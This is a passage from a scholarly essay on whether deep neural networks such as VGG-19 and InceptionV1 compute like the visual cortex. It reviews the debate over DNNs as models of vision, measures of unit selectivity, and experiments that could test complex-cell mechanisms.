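In one of the many commentaries published with the article, *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) point out that a neural network can express almost any mechanism, so the failures of current models do not refute the whole approach. They also see no need to choose between benchmarks and experiments, because natural images test a model broadly while designed images test it precisely. Researchers can run a network on any image, so they can search for the images most likely to expose a mistake.

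Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, accept that some claims for networks were exaggerated, but describe the failures as those of networks at one point in time. Some later networks, for example, favour shape about as strongly as people do. They also ask why critics single out networks when no other image-based model succeeds on many of the psychological findings. DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023), in *Let's move forward*, began turning the critics' list of findings into public benchmarks. On the first benchmark they built, some networks already fell within the noise ceiling of the human data. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, side more with the critics and argue that the mismatch between network and human strategies is getting worse.

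In their response, Bowers and colleagues say they do not want to abandon networks, but they object to requiring every model of vision to be able to process photographs. One of their counterexamples is Hubel and Wiesel's wiring diagram for simple and complex cells, which could not classify photographs but described a mechanism that people could test.

Golan and colleagues' defence works for networks as a class but doesn't support any particular resemblance. If networks can implement every candidate mechanism, we learn little from finding one that resembles V1. The claim that VGG-19 or InceptionV1 computes phase invariance as the cortex does is much more specific and could be false.

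### Is the single unit the right thing to compare?

Researchers disagree about how selective individual units are, partly because they measure selectivity differently. Zhou and colleagues called a unit an object detector if more than 75 per cent of the images that excited it most showed the same kind of object. Morcos and colleagues instead compared a unit's average response to one category, $\mu_A$, with its average response to everything else:

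$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_A-\mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A+\mu_{\neg A}}$$

They found that highly selective units were not especially important to a network's performance, which seemed to contradict Zhou and colleagues.

Gale and colleagues applied these two measures and others to the same units in AlexNet and found that these two gave misleadingly high estimates of selectivity. The first considers only the top 60 images. With about 720 correctly classified images per category, a unit could get a perfect score and still miss more than 90 per cent of them. The second can be high even when most of the images that activate a unit come from other categories. Suppose that a unit responds to 10 per cent of the images in one of 1,000 equally large categories and to 1 per cent of all other images, always with the same strength. Its selectivity is 0.82, yet only about one in a hundred of the images that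 activate it belongs to the category. Even the most selective hidden units were poor object detectors when judged by their hits and false alarms.

Those units are in late layers, and an edge filter is simpler to measure than a lamp detector. The lesson about measures still applies, since a unit can count as complex by its F1/F0 ratio but fail a stricter test of phase invariance.

Individual units may be the wrong thing to compare. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. They also found that the network spreads the output of a clean car detector over several units in the next layer that mainly detect dogs. Biological neurons also mix features. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, gives the example of dopamine neurons, which signal both the value of a stimulus and how much it stands out. If both systems mix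 features, matching units to neurons one by one could miss a shared feature or match two unrelated mixtures.

Single units are still worth studying because rectification acts on each unit separately, so it matters how a layer divides its features among them. Adding two filter outputs and then rectifying the sum gives a different result from rectifying each output and then adding. A full description of the algorithm must include both the directions that carry features and the units where the nonlinear steps happen.

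### Comparing algorithms

Some researchers now want to use interpretability methods to look for algorithms that networks and brains share. *Explaining Brain Computation Through Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* proposes two approaches. Researchers can treat a mechanism found inside a network as a hypothesis about neurons, or they can take a network that already matches brain recordings and look for the components responsible. For complex cells, the first approach might involve starting from the complex Gabor circuit and testing whether real complex cells also combine simple cells of opposite polarity. The second might involve taking the layer of VGG-19 that best predicts V1 and finding which of its channels the predictions for complex cells depend on.

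Ba's group developed DUNL, a form of sparse autoencoder that splits recorded neural activity into a few recurring components, even for a single neuron on a single trial. It separated the value and salience signals in dopamine neurons. Using related methods on artificial networks and brains would make them easier to compare, but Ba asks whether the components such methods extract are the true ones. Two autoencoders could also find similar components because they make the same assumptions.

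*Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on what neuroscience and machine learning have borrowed from each other, gives a more pessimistic account of circuit analysis. In the worst case, the number of interventions needed to understand a circuit fully grows exponentially with its number of neurons. Interventions can also mislead researchers into attributing a function to the wrong part of the network. The worst case need not apply to early vision, though. A second-layer unit in InceptionV1 adds up 64 inputs before rectifying, so removing the inputs one at a time and measuring that sum shows what each contributes, without testing all $2^{64}$ combinations.

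### What would count as evidence

The most direct test of shared computation would be to make matching interventions in the network and the cortex. Experimenters could block excitation among complex cells while sparing their input from simple cells. The complex cells' F1/F0 ratios should rise towards 1.57 if they depend on recurrent amplification, but change little if they depend on feedforward pooling. A second experiment would remove the inputs of one polarity. In a network unit that combines an idealised pair of inputs with opposite polarities, removing one input raises the ratio from 0 to 1.57. If a complex cell uses the same circuit, silencing the simple cells of one polarity that feed it should make it sensitive to polarity, while silencing an equal number of simple cells with other preferences should not.

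Predictions made in advance would be more convincing than resemblances noticed afterwards. Ding and colleagues, for example, compared their mouse neurons with the high-low frequency detectors only after the fact. Golan and colleagues recommend "controversial stimuli", images chosen because competing models make different predictions for them. A suddenly flashed grating would be a better test than an ordinary drifting one, to which all three mechanisms can respond in nearly the same way. Under recurrent amplification, a complex cell's first spikes should depend on phase and its later ones much less, while a complex cell that pools simple cells should tolerate changes in phase from the start. A model-recovery test could check beforehand whether realistic recordings would be enough to distinguish these two mechanisms.

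The last requirement is matched wiring, which extends Olah and colleagues' standard for networks to the brain. Testing for it there would require knowing the orientations, phases and polarities of many simple cells that feed the same complex cell, and Ding and colleagues' reconstruction does not yet trace enough inputs to each cell. In the networks, anyone with the weights could already check whether complex Gabor units in several architectures combine the same phases, and whether ResNet-50 has the circuit.
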